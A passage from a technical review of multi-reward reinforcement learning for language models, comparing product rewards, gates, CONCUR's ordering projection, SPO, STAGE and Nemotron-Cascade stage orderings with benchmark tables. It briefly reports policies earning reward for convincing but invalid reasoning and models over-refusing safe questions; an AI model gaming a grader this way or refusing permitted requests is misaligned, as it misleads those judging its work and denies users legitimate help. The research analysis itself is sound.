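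With the product, brevity adds more to the reward when the response is more successful. Raising $S$ by 0.1 adds 0.09 if $R = 0.9$, 0.01 if $R = 0.1$, and nothing if $R = 0$. If $R$ can only be 0 or 1, the product is the same as a gate on correctness, so the two differ only when $R$ is graded.

GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward. Li, Lou and colleagues split the result into three parts:

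$$\hat R - \mathrm{mean}(\hat R) = (S - \bar S)\,R + (R - \bar R)\,\bar S - \mathrm{Cov}(R, S)$$

The first part is how far the response's length factor exceeds the group's average $\bar S$, multiplied by the response's own task reward. The second part is how far its task reward exceeds the average $\bar R$, multiplied by the average length factor. The third part is the covariance of $R$ and $S$, which is the same for every response in the group, so it cannot change their ranking. If a developer instead adds $\lambda S$ to the reward, the length part is $\lambda(S - \bar S)$, and a bad response gains as much from being short as a good one does.

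However, GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can remove the link between length's influence and task success. If all responses to a prompt have the same nonzero task reward $c$, their products are $cS$, and the division cancels $c$. Length then has the same influence whether $c$ is 0.1 or 1. The link holds only if task rewards differ within the group or are all exactly zero.

GR³ outperformed ordinary GRPO in training on chat. The team trained two Qwen3 models, using a learned reward model to score each response relative to a reference response and a sigmoid to keep $R$ between 0 and 1. Ordinary GRPO raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat test, from 77.2 to 90.6, but lengthened its answers from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. GR³ raised the score to 92.8 with answers of 1,178 tokens. On AlpacaEval, which corrects for length, GRPO lowered the 4-billion-parameter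 model's score from 40.1 to 33.9, while GR³ raised it to 44.1.

The sigmoid may explain much of why answers under GR³ first grew longer and then shrank, a pattern the team attributes to the product. The sigmoid flattens as answers improve, so each further point from the reward model adds less to $R$, and a fixed length penalty becomes relatively heavier. With the chat setting of $\alpha = 0.00133$, lengthening an answer by one average length lowers the reward about as much as losing 0.003 reward-model points at $R = 0.5$, and 0.13 points at $R = 0.99$. With a plain sum and the same penalty, the equivalent losses would be about 0.005 and 0.13 points. For answers better than the reference, the product and the sum therefore penalize length in much the same way.

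### Every threshold tried fell short

To test a gate with a learned reward, Li, Lou and colleagues turned the length factor into a penalty that applies only above a threshold $\tau$:

$$\hat R = \begin{cases} R + (S - 1) & \text{if } R > \tau \\ R & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The team tried several thresholds. With each one, the policy earned a lower task reward than with standard GRPO, and its answers became shorter than the original model's. They attribute this to the discontinuity at the threshold. The product matched standard GRPO's task reward and shortened answers less.

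This is direct evidence against gates on a learned score, but ALaRM's gate is a different kind. Since $S - 1$ is always negative, the reward falls at the threshold, as in the penalty column of the table. ALaRM adds positive bonuses, so its reward rises at the threshold and gives the policy no incentive to stay below it.

The explanation is also doubtful if these runs used the same $\alpha$ as the main chat experiment. The drop at the threshold would then be only about 0.0013 for an answer of average length. The gated reward would be almost identical to the product above the threshold and would have no length penalty below it, so it is hard to see how it could have made answers shorter than the product did. A larger $\alpha$ in the threshold runs would make the result easier to understand, but it would also make the comparison less fair to the gate.

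### Softening a gate on right and wrong answers

A smooth rule makes most sense when the primary reward is itself graded. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a search-agent reward of this kind, with a gate that opens gradually as a partial-credit measure of accuracy rises. When the primary reward is simply right or wrong, no responses lie near the threshold, so softening the gate only gives wrong answers some of the auxiliary reward.

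*H²R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) tested this on mathematics. A language model judged whether each solution was correct and scored its reasoning from 1 to 5. Wrong solutions received no reward, and correct ones received 0.6 plus up to 0.4 for their reasoning. The model trained with this hard gate solved 45.65% of the test problems, compared with 41.30% for a softer gate that gave wrong solutions some reward and 39.13% for a plain sum. Without a gate, 34.2% of wrong solutions scored at least 3 for reasoning, so the policy could get a good part of the reward with convincing but invalid arguments.

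The dataset has 151 problems, of which 105 were for training. That leaves 46 for testing, so the hard gate leads the soft gate by two problems and the sum by three. The hard gate's advantage is plausible, but the test is too small to establish it.

### No priority above the threshold

In *CONCUR*, Leng and colleagues raise a different objection. Even a well-placed threshold can give the worse response a higher total reward. Under their gate, a response passes if its primary score is at least 0.5. A passing response keeps its full auxiliary score, while a failing response's auxiliary score is capped at its primary score. Suppose one essay scores 0.9 on the primary reward and 0.2 for length, and another scores 0.6 and 1.0. Both pass, and the second gets the higher total, 1.6 to 1.1, despite its lower primary score.

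Leng and colleagues measured how often this kind of conflict arose when they trained Qwen3-4B with GDPO, which normalises each reward separately. They calculated the share of each auxiliary reward's signal that went against the order of the primary scores. For writing, this share rose during training from 29% to 60% for the length reward, and from 22% to 51% for the score from a general reward model. In groups of eight, an auxiliary reward unrelated to the primary one would have a share of about 75%, not far above where the length reward ended.

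In mathematics the share is always zero, because a wrong answer gets no length reward and so can never score higher than a correct one on length. The damage comes from groups in which every response is correct.

### When every response passes

The arithmetic behind their eight-response example shows why even a tiny auxiliary difference can matter. All eight answers are correct. Seven have the same auxiliary score, and the eighth scores lower by $\delta$. The group's average is then $\delta/8$ below the score of the seven, so the eighth answer is $7\delta/8$ below average. The sample standard deviation is $\delta/\sqrt 8$, which gives the eighth answer a normalised score of

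$$-\frac{7\delta/8}{\delta/\sqrt{8}} = -\frac{7}{\sqrt 8} \approx -2.47$$

The size of the difference cancels out, so a difference of 0.01 has the same effect as one of 0.5. The primary reward contributes nothing because it is the same for all eight answers. The penalty is larger than the −1.87 total for a wrong answer in the example's half-correct group, where the two rewards contribute −0.935 each.

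*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the same effect for training without known answers, where a response earns reward for agreeing with the majority. If every response agrees, the agreement reward alone produces no update, but adding a small auxiliary reward produces a full-strength update, even if the unanimous answer is wrong. An ungated length penalty also produces full-strength updates in groups where every answer is wrong. Applying the penalty only to correct answers prevents this, as *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) shows, but the penalty still has the same effect in groups where every answer is correct.

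Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would stop tiny differences from becoming large advantages. But subtracting the group's average is enough to turn a correct answer's advantage negative, as Vollmer (2026), in *Think Twice*, found when training a model called Logos. A correct answer earned 1 if it was no longer than the median correct answer and 0.5 if it was longer, while a wrong answer earned 0. With half the correct answers short, the average reward in a group of 16 depends on how many are correct:

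| Correct answers out of 16 | Average reward | Long correct answer, relative to average |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.375 | +0.125 |
| 10 | 0.469 | +0.031 |
| 12 | 0.563 | −0.063 |
| 16 | 0.750 | −0.250 |

Once more than two thirds of the answers in a group are correct, training makes the longer correct ones less likely. Between steps 50 and 78, as more groups passed the two-thirds mark, the score of Vollmer's model fell from 42.4% to 24.2% on a mathematics competition and from 41.4% to 34.3% on graduate-level science questions. Vollmer's remedy sets the advantage of a correct answer to zero whenever it would be negative. Three later models trained with this rule, but on other tasks, and Vollmer did not repeat the affected run, so this explanation for the decline remains a plausible guess.

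A developer who rewards brevity may want a long correct answer to receive a negative advantage, because this trains the policy to give the shorter of two correct answers. This preference for brevity is harmless on easy problems, but a policy that learns it from many easy problems may also shorten its reasoning on hard ones.

Li, Lou and colleagues prove that a weaker length penalty can't prevent the change of sign in a group where every answer is correct. The advantages must average zero, so some of the longer answers get a negative advantage however small the penalty's weight $\alpha$ is. They leave such groups out of training. For the other groups, they choose the largest $\alpha$ at which a top-scoring answer of average length almost never gets a negative advantage. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) calculates separate advantages for correctness and length. It applies the length advantage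 only under certain conditions, multiplying it by a fixed weight and subtracting it from the correctness advantage. The length score therefore can't change the correctness advantage itself, but the length advantage can still outweigh it.

### Restoring the order

CONCUR corrects the auxiliary scores after GDPO has normalised them. For each group, it finds the scores $v$ closest to the normalised auxiliary scores $z$ that never contradict the primary scores $p$:

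$$\min_{v} \sum_i (v_i - z_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v_i \ge v_j \;\text{ whenever } p_i > p_j$$

Mathematicians call this a *projection*. To compute it, a program sorts the responses by primary score and looks for neighbours whose auxiliary scores are in the wrong order. It replaces those scores with their average and repeats until no conflicts remain. In the invented group below, only B and C conflict.

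| Response | Primary score | Auxiliary, normalised | After projection | GDPO total | CONCUR total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −1.2 | −1.2 | −2.3 | −2.3 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 | **0.5** | −0.2 |
| C | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | **0.9** |
| D | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The totals include the normalised primary scores. GDPO ranks B above C, although C has the higher primary reward. The projection gives B and C the same auxiliary score, so C ranks above B. The projection leaves A and D unchanged.

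A second rule gives all responses with the maximum primary score the average of their auxiliary scores. In the example with eight correct answers, every auxiliary score becomes zero and the group no longer affects the policy.

When the primary reward is binary and a group contains both right and wrong answers, the corrected length scores are a multiple of the correctness scores. If every answer is right, they are all zero. For mathematics, CONCUR therefore trains on correctness alone, with extra weight on some groups.

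Leng and colleagues also tested an adaptive version, CONCUR-A, which uses an auxiliary reward to rank top-scoring responses if that reward has agreed with the primary reward more often than it has contradicted it on other passing responses. The standard version, CONCUR-T, never uses auxiliary rewards this way.

### Results on three models

CONCUR was meant to keep the mathematics gains that came from dropping the gated auxiliary rewards while avoiding the loss in writing. On Qwen3-4B, dropping them from GDPO raised the mathematics score by 7.9 points and lowered the writing score by 5.3. Each cell in the table gives the average scores for mathematics, for writing and for all 15 benchmarks, which also cover programming and instruction following.

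| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 41.3 / 62.3 / 54.3 | 46.6 / 66.2 / 58.4 | 50.2 / 58.6 / 53.9 |
| GDPO, auxiliary weights halved | 43.3 / 58.8 / 54.6 | 47.4 / 65.9 / 58.3 | 52.8 / 59.4 / 55.7 |
| GDPO, no gated auxiliaries | 49.2 / 57.0 / 56.7 | 55.5 / 61.6 / 60.5 | **59.4** / 49.9 / 57.8 |
| GRPO without the division | 40.9 / 58.1 / 53.0 | 47.6 / 62.7 / 58.1 | 53.4 / 59.2 / 55.9 |
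| CONCUR, order rule only | 42.2 / 66.8 / 55.5 | 47.4 / **73.8** / 60.3 | 49.0 / **64.0** / 55.5 |
| CONCUR-T | 48.8 / **68.6** / 58.7 | **56.4** / 73.6 / **64.0** | 56.5 / 61.5 / 59.1 |
| CONCUR-A | **49.5** / 66.8 / **58.8** | 55.9 / 73.2 / 63.2 | 58.3 / 61.1 / **59.4** |

Both full versions beat GDPO by more than four points overall on every model. They also had higher overall averages than six other ways of calculating advantages.

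The two rules contribute on different tasks. The order rule alone raised writing scores by at least 4.5 points on every model, which fits the large share of conflicting signals in that task. It cannot change how mathematics responses are scored in training, so the changes of −1.3 to +0.8 points in the mathematics averages must come from chance or from training on the other tasks. These changes give a rough idea of how much small differences in the table mean.

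In CONCUR-T, adding the rule for top-scoring responses raised mathematics scores by 6.6 to 9.0 points, well beyond the variation seen with the order rule alone. On OLMo-3, it also raised the programming average by 5.5 points, because many programs passed every test and only the length reward separated them.

Neither removing the division from GRPO nor halving the weights solved the problem. In both cases the length reward still ranked the correct answers. The opposite approach, applying auxiliary rewards only among passing responses, did even worse. Tan and colleagues' PAPO, which takes this approach and is unrelated to Yuan and colleagues' method of the same name, had the lowest mathematics score of the seven existing estimators on every model.

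Some of the improvement in writing was probably specific to the judge that scored the benchmarks, which had also supplied the primary reward in training. With a judge from a different model family, CONCUR-T's lead over GDPO in writing fell from 6.3 to 2.2 points on Qwen3-4B, from 7.4 to 5.6 on Qwen3-8B and from 2.9 to 0.9 on OLMo-3.

The adaptive version, CONCUR-A, added complexity for little benefit, with an overall score within one point of CONCUR-T's on each model. On Qwen3-8B, the length reward for programming agreed with test results only slightly more often than it contradicted them, but that was enough for CONCUR-A to use it, and the programming score ended 2.4 points below CONCUR-T's.

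On OLMo-3, dropping the auxiliary rewards gave better scores than CONCUR in both mathematics and programming, so CONCUR is also no improvement for a developer who cares only about those two.

### Which faults apply to ALaRM

ALaRM avoids the problem of groups in which every response has the maximum score. Lai and colleagues trained with PPO, which compares each response with a value model's prediction and does not rescale rewards within the group of answers to one prompt. Their holistic score also has no maximum, so it still separates good responses. In question answering, a difference of 0.01 in the aspect reward remains tiny next to a holistic score with a weight of 5. A milder form of Vollmer's problem remains, because a good response still gets a negative advantage if the value model predicted a higher reward.

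Noise in the holistic score softens the jump in reward at the threshold. A response whose true quality is exactly at the threshold passes about half the time, and the chance of passing rises gradually with quality. Suppose the scoring error has a standard deviation of 0.5 on ALaRM's normalised scale. For a three-sentence answer near the threshold, the bonus of about 1.7 increases the noise in the reward by about 28%. But it also increases the average reward for a real improvement by about 27%, so the bonus makes the policy only slightly harder to train.

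The jump matters more in translation, where passing adds about 18.5 to the reward and the holistic weight is only 3. Near the threshold, the noise grows about sevenfold and the reward for a real improvement grows about sixfold. Away from it, an improvement of one standard deviation that doesn't cross the threshold adds only 3. The policy therefore gets a much stronger signal to cross the threshold than to improve otherwise.

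GR³'s product would not be a simple replacement, because ALaRM's normalised scores are negative for responses below the starting average. Multiplying a negative score by a larger factor lowers it further, so a poor response would earn more by scoring badly on the second reward. The developer would first have to make the holistic scores positive, as Li, Lou and colleagues did with a sigmoid.

Above the threshold, nothing in ALaRM prevents the specific reward from reversing the holistic reward's ranking of two answers, whatever the training algorithm. For example, an answer with a holistic score of 0.7 and five true sentences earns 6.6, while one with a score of 0.9 and three true sentences earns 6.4. In translation, three extra correct tokens make up for general quality that is half a standard deviation lower.

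Whether that is a fault depends on which reward is more accurate. Leng and colleagues assume that the primary reward should always take priority, and they acknowledge that their order rule is wrong for a developer who would let an auxiliary reward outweigh a small primary difference. ALaRM is designed to allow this. Lai and colleagues added the factuality score because they expected the holistic reward to be too noisy to rank good answers reliably. Under CONCUR's order rule, the factuality score could rarely correct that ranking, because two continuous scores almost never tie. Reversals caused by extra length are harder to defend, because they reward an answer for having more sentences rather than for being more accurate.

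## Do earlier objectives survive later stages?

A gate applies the same rule throughout training, but a change of stage can leave an earlier reward with no influence. In some experiments, later stages erased earlier objectives almost completely. In others, the model lost hardly anything over thousands of training steps.

Some loss is unavoidable when two rewards favour different responses. A drop in the earlier reward's score is therefore evidence against training in stages only if it is larger than the drop from training on both rewards at once, and few experiments include that comparison.

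### SPO with and without its protecting term

Lou and colleagues tested SPO, with its extra term that protects earlier dimensions, on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used 26,900 response pairs, ranked separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. For the main comparison, they made the task harder by adding refusals, which are completely harmless but completely unhelpful.

Lou and colleagues trained for harmlessness first and helpfulness second on the original data. They reversed the order on the altered data because the refusals could make a model overfit to harmlessness and lose variety in its language. They report no run with the opposite order on either dataset, so their results test the protecting term but not the effect of the order.

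Without the term, SPO becomes plain sequential DPO. Lou and colleagues trained 7B models on the altered data, with two passes for helpfulness and then five for harmlessness. After each harmlessness pass, they asked the models 200 safe questions and counted the refusals.

| Pass through the harmlessness data | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals without the term | 62.5% | 30.5% | 41.5% | 45.5% | 46.0% |
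| Refusals with the term | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The effect is surprisingly large for a weight of $\alpha = 0.1$, which only slightly weakens the update on a conflicting pair when the first-round rewards differ by 3. But refusals are easy to recognise and nearly always lose on helpfulness, so the difference after the first round may have been much larger. With a difference of 30, the update would start at about a tenth of its normal size, and the model would learn very little from the pair in the second round. Lou and colleagues do not report these differences, so this explanation is a guess. The dataset was also built to provoke refusals, so the 62.5% does not show how often ordinary sequential training would produce them.

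Lou and colleagues also ran a second test in which the objectives did not conflict. They took 10,000 pairs and defined four artificial dimensions, each with its own marker token. In each round, the preferred response contained that round's marker, while the other three markers appeared at random with a probability of 10%. A response can contain all four markers, so an ideal policy would always include them all. The table shows the share of responses that contained each marker after one pass per dimension.

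| Method | Marker 1 | Marker 2 | Marker 3 | Marker 4 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | 98.0% | 77.7% | 64.7% | 83.3% | 50.3% |
| Plain sequential DPO | 10.7% | 1.3% | 0% | 99.7% | 0% |

This is the clearest case of forgetting in the literature on ordered rewards, because no trade-off required it. Later rounds removed the earlier markers just by training on text in which they were rare, without penalising them. SPO kept far more of the earlier markers than plain DPO but learned the last one less reliably. Among the three protected markers, the earliest did best, which fits the larger total weight that SPO gives to earlier dimensions.

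The term matters less for ordinary qualities. Lou and colleagues used HelpSteer2, a dataset of 10,100 pairs, to train for helpfulness, correctness, coherence and verbosity, in that order. SPO beat plain sequential DPO in 57.3% of comparisons on helpfulness, 55.3% on correctness, 57.6% on coherence and 49.4% on verbosity. A correct and coherent answer is usually helpful too, so the later rounds probably reinforced much of the training from the first.

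### What SPO beat and what it lost to

GPT-4 also compared SPO's responses with those of other methods, scoring each pair once in each order. The table shows SPO's win rates after training on the altered data, with the 7B result before the 13B one. Bold marks the comparisons SPO lost. The first two test sets measure helpfulness, and the last two measure harmlessness.

| SPO against | HH-helpful | AlpacaEval | HH-harmless | SafeRLHF |
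|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential DPO | 81.5 / 81.5 | 78.0 / 81.5 | **41.9** / 57.5 | **40.5** / 54.3 |
| Safe RLHF | 77.7 / 82.8 | 64.9 / 74.4 | 58.1 / 53.1 | 55.8 / 51.3 |
| RLHF with reward shaping | 80.8 / 85.3 | 67.6 / 73.4 | 58.0 / 75.0 | 56.5 / 78.9 |
| DPO on mixed labels | 87.3 / 59.9 | 77.9 / 59.0 | 57.7 / 58.6 | 55.4 / 60.0 |
| DPO on helpfulness only | **47.9** / **47.2** | **47.7** / **44.1** | 63.3 / 76.1 | 65.8 / 77.6 |
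| DPO on harmlessness only | 64.6 / 64.0 | 68.6 / 66.3 | **48.1** / 51.8 | **46.3** / 51.0 |

SPO nearly matches each specialist on the dimension that specialist was trained on and clearly beats it on the other. The SafeRLHF test used only 300 questions, so win rates between about 44% and 56% there could be due to chance. Lou and colleagues also averaged the parameters of the two DPO specialists. SPO won 79.0% of comparisons with this merged model on AlpacaEval but only 41.2% on SafeRLHF. Lou and colleagues suggest that harmless responses follow simpler patterns, such as refusals, and that these patterns dominate when two models are merged.

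At 13B, plain sequential DPO lost to SPO even on harmlessness, the last objective it had trained on. According to Lou and colleagues, its responses had become extremely simple. The score GPT-4 gave on the harmlessness questions averaged safety, understanding of the user's intent and quality of language, so a curt refusal could do badly on two of the three.

In the first and last rows, SPO beat the 7B sequential model on HH-helpful 81.5% of the time but beat the harmlessness-only model just 64.6% of the time. By this indirect comparison, a model trained on helpfulness and then harmlessness was less helpful than one never trained on helpfulness. Forgetting the whole first round would only have brought it down to the harmlessness-only model's level, so the second round must have reduced its helpfulness further.

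On the original data, where harmlessness was trained first, the 7B version of SPO beat plain sequential DPO in about 76–77% of comparisons on harmlessness and 53–56% on helpfulness. The advantage is again larger on the dimension trained first, which is good evidence that the term protects whichever objective comes earlier.

The evidence that SPO beats flat training is much weaker. The mixed-label baseline put harmlessness first, but when both responses were harmless, it chose the winner at random when it should have chosen the more helpful one. The two reinforcement learning baselines used the default settings of their published code. Lou and colleagues did not train a DPO model on a properly weighted combination of both rankings.

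### Where STAGE gains its lead

STAGE adds objectives one at a time and keeps every earlier one in the reward, so it should be less prone to forgetting than SPO. Tong and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on 15 objectives this way. The trained model averaged 44.81 across 16 benchmark scores, with GPT-5 as the main judge. The average was 32.78 before training, 39.32 after training on one overall score covering all 15 criteria, and 39.18 after training on an equally weighted sum. They repeated the comparison on Llama3-8B-Instruct.

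Two of the 16 scores account for this lead. Both come from OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal. One is for its toxic prompts and the other is for its hard subset, safe requests that models tend to refuse. The averages below, calculated from the published scores, separate these two from the other 14.

| Training | Qwen3-0.6B, OR-Bench | Qwen3-0.6B, other 14 | Llama3-8B, OR-Bench | Llama3-8B, other 14 |
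|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 34.4 | 32.3 | 55.3 |
| One overall score | 29.9 | 40.7 | 44.7 | 59.4 |
| Equally weighted sum | 27.4 | **40.9** | 38.3 | 59.3 |
| STAGE | **76.4** | 40.3 | **79.5** | **60.6** |

On the other 14 scores, STAGE is slightly behind flat training with the smaller model and slightly ahead with the larger one. The OR-Bench improvement is still valuable, because a policy can't do well on both parts simply by refusing more or less. But the improvement is in one area, and it came with losses elsewhere. For example, the smaller model scored 52.1 on detecting hate speech with STAGE, compared with 71.2 after training on the single overall score.

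The stages may not be the main cause of the OR-Bench gain. In an ablation that kept only STAGE's adaptive weights, which favour the lowest-scoring objectives, the small model scored 88.2 on the toxic prompts and 51.5 on the hard subset, compared with 89.0 and 63.9 for the full method. Tong and colleagues report an average of 38.13 for this ablation, but the 16 scores in its row average 41.25. With that correction, the two stability gates add about 1 point to the average and the hard-to-easy order adds another 2.6. It is unclear how closely this ablation resembles flat training, because Tong and colleagues say they have not yet run a control with adaptive weights on all objectives at once.

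The test of the patience limit, which caps the length of each stage, gives similar evidence. The policy averaged 42.47 with a limit of 15 steps, 44.50 with 30 and 45.23 with 100, compared with 39.51 for the single overall score under the same judge. With the 15-step limit, all 15 objectives were active by about step 210 of 600, so most of the run used every objective, and roughly half of STAGE's lead remained.

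Tong and colleagues ran each configuration once, used only automatic judges and did not measure forgetting for each objective. Their development score, which combines all objectives, rose as they added new ones, but it could have risen even if performance on an early objective fell. STAGE's results are therefore at best indirect evidence that keeping a reward active preserves what the model learned from it.

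### A weak test of SPO

Tong and colleagues also trained models with an adapted version of SPO, and average scores fell sharply. Qwen3-0.6B dropped from 32.78 before training to 6.63, or to 5.23 with the order of the stages reversed. Llama3-8B dropped from 52.38 to 23.05, or to 14.83 with the order reversed. They take this as support for keeping earlier objectives active.

The adaptation differs from SPO in important ways. Tong and colleagues had no pairs ranked separately on each of the 15 dimensions, so they split their prompts into 15 subsets by source and used each subset as a stand-in for one dimension. They list only ten sources, including olympiad mathematics, medical reasoning and creative writing. None of these corresponds neatly to an objective such as candour or balanced perspectives. They describe a KL penalty towards the previous stage's model but do not mention SPO's protecting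 term.

The scores suggest that training broke down. When asked to identify computer-generated reviews, the adapted model was right 5.4% of the time, while the untrained model was right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. A model that had merely forgotten the task should also score about 50%, so the adapted model had presumably stopped giving usable labels. Yet it scored 6.09 on AlpacaEval, a test of chat, above the untrained model's 3.25. The result is a reason for caution about running 15 short stages on loosely matched data, but it is very weak evidence about SPO as Lou and colleagues designed it.

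### Scores after each stage of Nemotron-Cascade

The first Nemotron-Cascade report contains the most detailed record of what happens to earlier abilities during later stages. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA tested their models after every stage. The table shows scores for the 8B model that can answer with or without visible reasoning. Bold marks each ability's score immediately after the stage that trained it.

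| After | Chat (ArenaHard) | Instructions (IFEval) | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | Software repair (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of examples | 70.0 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 56.7 | 26.1 |
| General preferences (RLHF) | **90.1** | 50.1 | 75.0 | 67.2 | 28.2 |
| Instruction following | 88.0 | **90.4** | 75.2 | 66.7 | 28.3 |
| Mathematics | 87.0 | 92.1 | **81.9** | 67.4 | 30.6 |
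| Programming | 87.8 | 90.7 | 80.5 | **71.5** | 31.6 |
| Software engineering | 87.9 | 90.2 | 80.1 | 71.1 | **37.2** |

The largest loss by far was in instruction following, which fell after RLHF and more than recovered in the next stage. After that, no score fell by more than about 2 points in any stage. The programming stage raised the programming score by 4 points but lowered the mathematics score by 1.4, and the last stage improved software repair with almost no loss in the other scores.

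Performance on general preferences, the first objective in the sequence, fell the most among the objectives trained with reinforcement learning. RLHF raised the chat score by 20.1 points, and 17.9 of those points remained at the end of training. The two models that always reason before answering kept a smaller share of their gains, 14.1 of 18.2 points at 8B and 12.6 of 16.2 at 14B. Most of the loss occurred during the instruction-following stage, where the rewards conflict, and later stages did not fully reverse it.

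The model that can respond with or without reasoning kept more of its chat quality than the other two, even though its instruction-following stage lasted about 3,000 steps and theirs lasted about 800. That stage trained it only in the mode without reasoning, while the chat test used the reasoning mode. Separating the modes may have protected its chat quality, but a difference of a few points on one benchmark can't establish this.

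Wang and colleagues attribute most of the small changes after the mathematics stage to variation in the evaluation and in the choice of checkpoint, the saved version of the model that enters the next stage. If they chose checkpoints partly for their scores on earlier skills, the table understates how much an average run would forget. They also ran the stages in their preferred order and publish no figures for the run that put instruction following before RLHF. By contrast, leaving out the instruction-following stage before mathematics made little difference to the mathematics results, so some steps in the order matter more than others.

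The stage-by-stage results are strong evidence that a carefully arranged cascade can preserve earlier skills. They do not show that it preserves them better than joint training, because they compare each model with its predecessor and not with a model trained on all five domains together.

### Recovering losses by distillation

In Nemotron-Cascade 2, instruction following was trained first and survived six later stages almost intact. Yang and colleagues measured 83.1% on IFBench after the first stage and 82.9% in the finished model. But the later stages included some rehearsal, since one of them, distillation from earlier versions of the model, used instruction-following prompts.

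Some stages with automatically checked rewards made the model's outputs less varied and its reasoning shorter, which harmed mathematics, while RLHF could harm instruction following. In a test restricted to mathematics, the model started at 89.9% on AIME 2025, about 2 points lower than before any reinforcement learning. Distillation from that earlier version recovered the loss within 30 steps, reaching 92.0%, while ordinary GRPO recovered about half of it in 25 steps.

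On chat, distillation was faster than RLHF from the same starting point:

| Training | Steps | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| RLHF | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| RLHF | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation | 52 | **85.5** | 71.0 |

The step counts understate the training that distillation required, because they omit the separate RLHF run that produced its chat teacher. That teacher branched off from the original model and had not been through the preceding stages, so it had nothing to forget from them. Part of the final model's ability therefore comes from combining skills trained in parallel rather than preserving them through a sequence, which changes what the cascade demonstrates.

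The second report also shows that a finding about stages in one cascade may not hold in the next. In the first cascade, RLHF worked best with half the prompts in each answering mode. In the second, the same split brought slight gains but reduced instruction following so much that the model could not fully regain what it had learned in the earlier stage. Yang and colleagues therefore ran RLHF only in the reasoning mode.

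### Stages compared with mixed training

Other experiments do compare training in stages with joint training, and the results vary widely. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents in five environments, either one after another or in a random mixture. The agents trained sequentially forgot little and performed about as well as those trained on the mixture.

Yang, Wang and colleagues found much larger effects in *When Domains Interact* (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 5,000 problems from each of several domains, all with answers that a program can check. The table shows accuracy after training on each domain separately, after the best and worst sequences, and after mixed training.

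| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each domain | 82.8% | 38.3% | 88.1% | 69.7% |
| Logic, then mathematics, then science | **84.0%** | 36.7% | 87.3% | 69.3% |
| Science, then mathematics, then logic | 78.2% | 27.0% | 63.8% | 56.3% |
| All three mixed | 80.4% | **40.0%** | **95.4%** | **71.9%** |

Training in the best order caused almost no forgetting, but running the same stages in reverse lowered the average score by 13 points. In the reverse order, logic suffered most even though it was trained last. The model scored 24 points lower on logic than a model trained on logic alone. Forgetting can't explain this gap, since no stage followed logic, so the earlier stages must have made logic harder to learn. A developer who checks only whether old scores fall would miss this problem.

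Mixed training had the highest average, but combining objectives can reduce performance even without separate stages. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on four domains together and found that it did clearly worse in mathematics, chat and instruction following than with separate training on each. The gap in programming was smaller.

### Chat before mathematics, or after

Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant comparison for a general reward in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on general chat, with a learned reward model, and on mathematics, with a check for correct answers. They compared training on the two tasks in either order with training on both mixed together. Each stage made two passes through its data, and the mixed run had the same total number of steps as the sequential ones.

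Training on chat before mathematics produced similar trade-offs to the reverse order, with slightly better average performance. But it also led to more forgetting, as the later mathematics training sharply reduced chat performance, more than chat training reduced mathematics performance in the reverse order. Adding instruction following as a third stage further lowered the chat and mathematics scores.

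Training on chat first did better overall because of a second effect, which Cai and colleagues call *rigidity*, where one stage limits how much the model can learn in the next. A model that learned chat after mathematics scored 9.6 points lower on chat than a model trained on chat alone, while a model that learned mathematics after chat scored only 1.3 points lower on mathematics than a model trained on mathematics alone. Cai and colleagues attribute this difference to *entropy*, a measure of how varied the policy's next-token choices are. Mathematics training usually lowers entropy and chat training raises it, so a policy trained on chat first still explores many approaches when mathematics training begins.

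Chat, the general objective, therefore suffers in either order. If it comes first, mathematics training erases part of what the policy learned, and if it comes last, the policy learns it less well. Mixing the domains generally gave higher chat scores and lower mathematics scores than either sequence. Even with 90% mathematics prompts, the mixed model scored below the mathematics specialist.

Cai and colleagues then improved mixed training by removing the parts of each domain's update that oppose the other's, separately within each component of the network. They use the same projection that Jang and colleagues use to protect higher-priority teachers. Across mathematics, chat and instruction following, the method's average score was higher than that of ordinary mixed training by 4.5 points on Qwen and 4.3 on Llama. It also scored higher than both sequential orders, which suggests that handling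 conflicts within an update can matter more than choosing the best sequence.

### Should the general reward come first?

Two findings favour an early general stage as preparation for later ones. In the first Nemotron-Cascade, RLHF raised the 8B models' programming scores by more than 10 points and shortened the later mathematics stage. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, chat training made the policy better able to learn mathematics.

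The evidence suggests, however, that the general objective itself does not survive later stages well. Chat quality declined more than any other skill trained with reinforcement learning in Nemotron-Cascade, and it also dropped sharply in Cai and colleagues' chat-first run. Nemotron-Cascade 2 did better with RLHF in fourth place, but so much else had changed that its higher scores are weak evidence about the effect of the order. STAGE tends to add the broad objectives last, but Tong and colleagues did not test the reverse order under the same controller.

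An early general stage makes most sense when the starting model is wordy or often fails to finish its answers, because every later stage benefits. If the model already writes well, a developer has less to gain and may prefer to train general preferences late or repeat them briefly at the end. In either case, keeping the general reward active or rehearsing it through distillation looks safer than relying on the order of the stages alone. The direct evidence for this is thin, because SPO protects earlier rewards in a different way and STAGE's results don't separate retention from other effects.

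None of these studies varies only the order and the retention of the rewards. In Cai and colleagues' work, which comes closest, each reward has its own prompts, so a change of stage changes the questions as well as the reward. A cleaner experiment would use one set of prompts, one general reward and one specific reward such as factuality, with the same total number of generated responses in every run:

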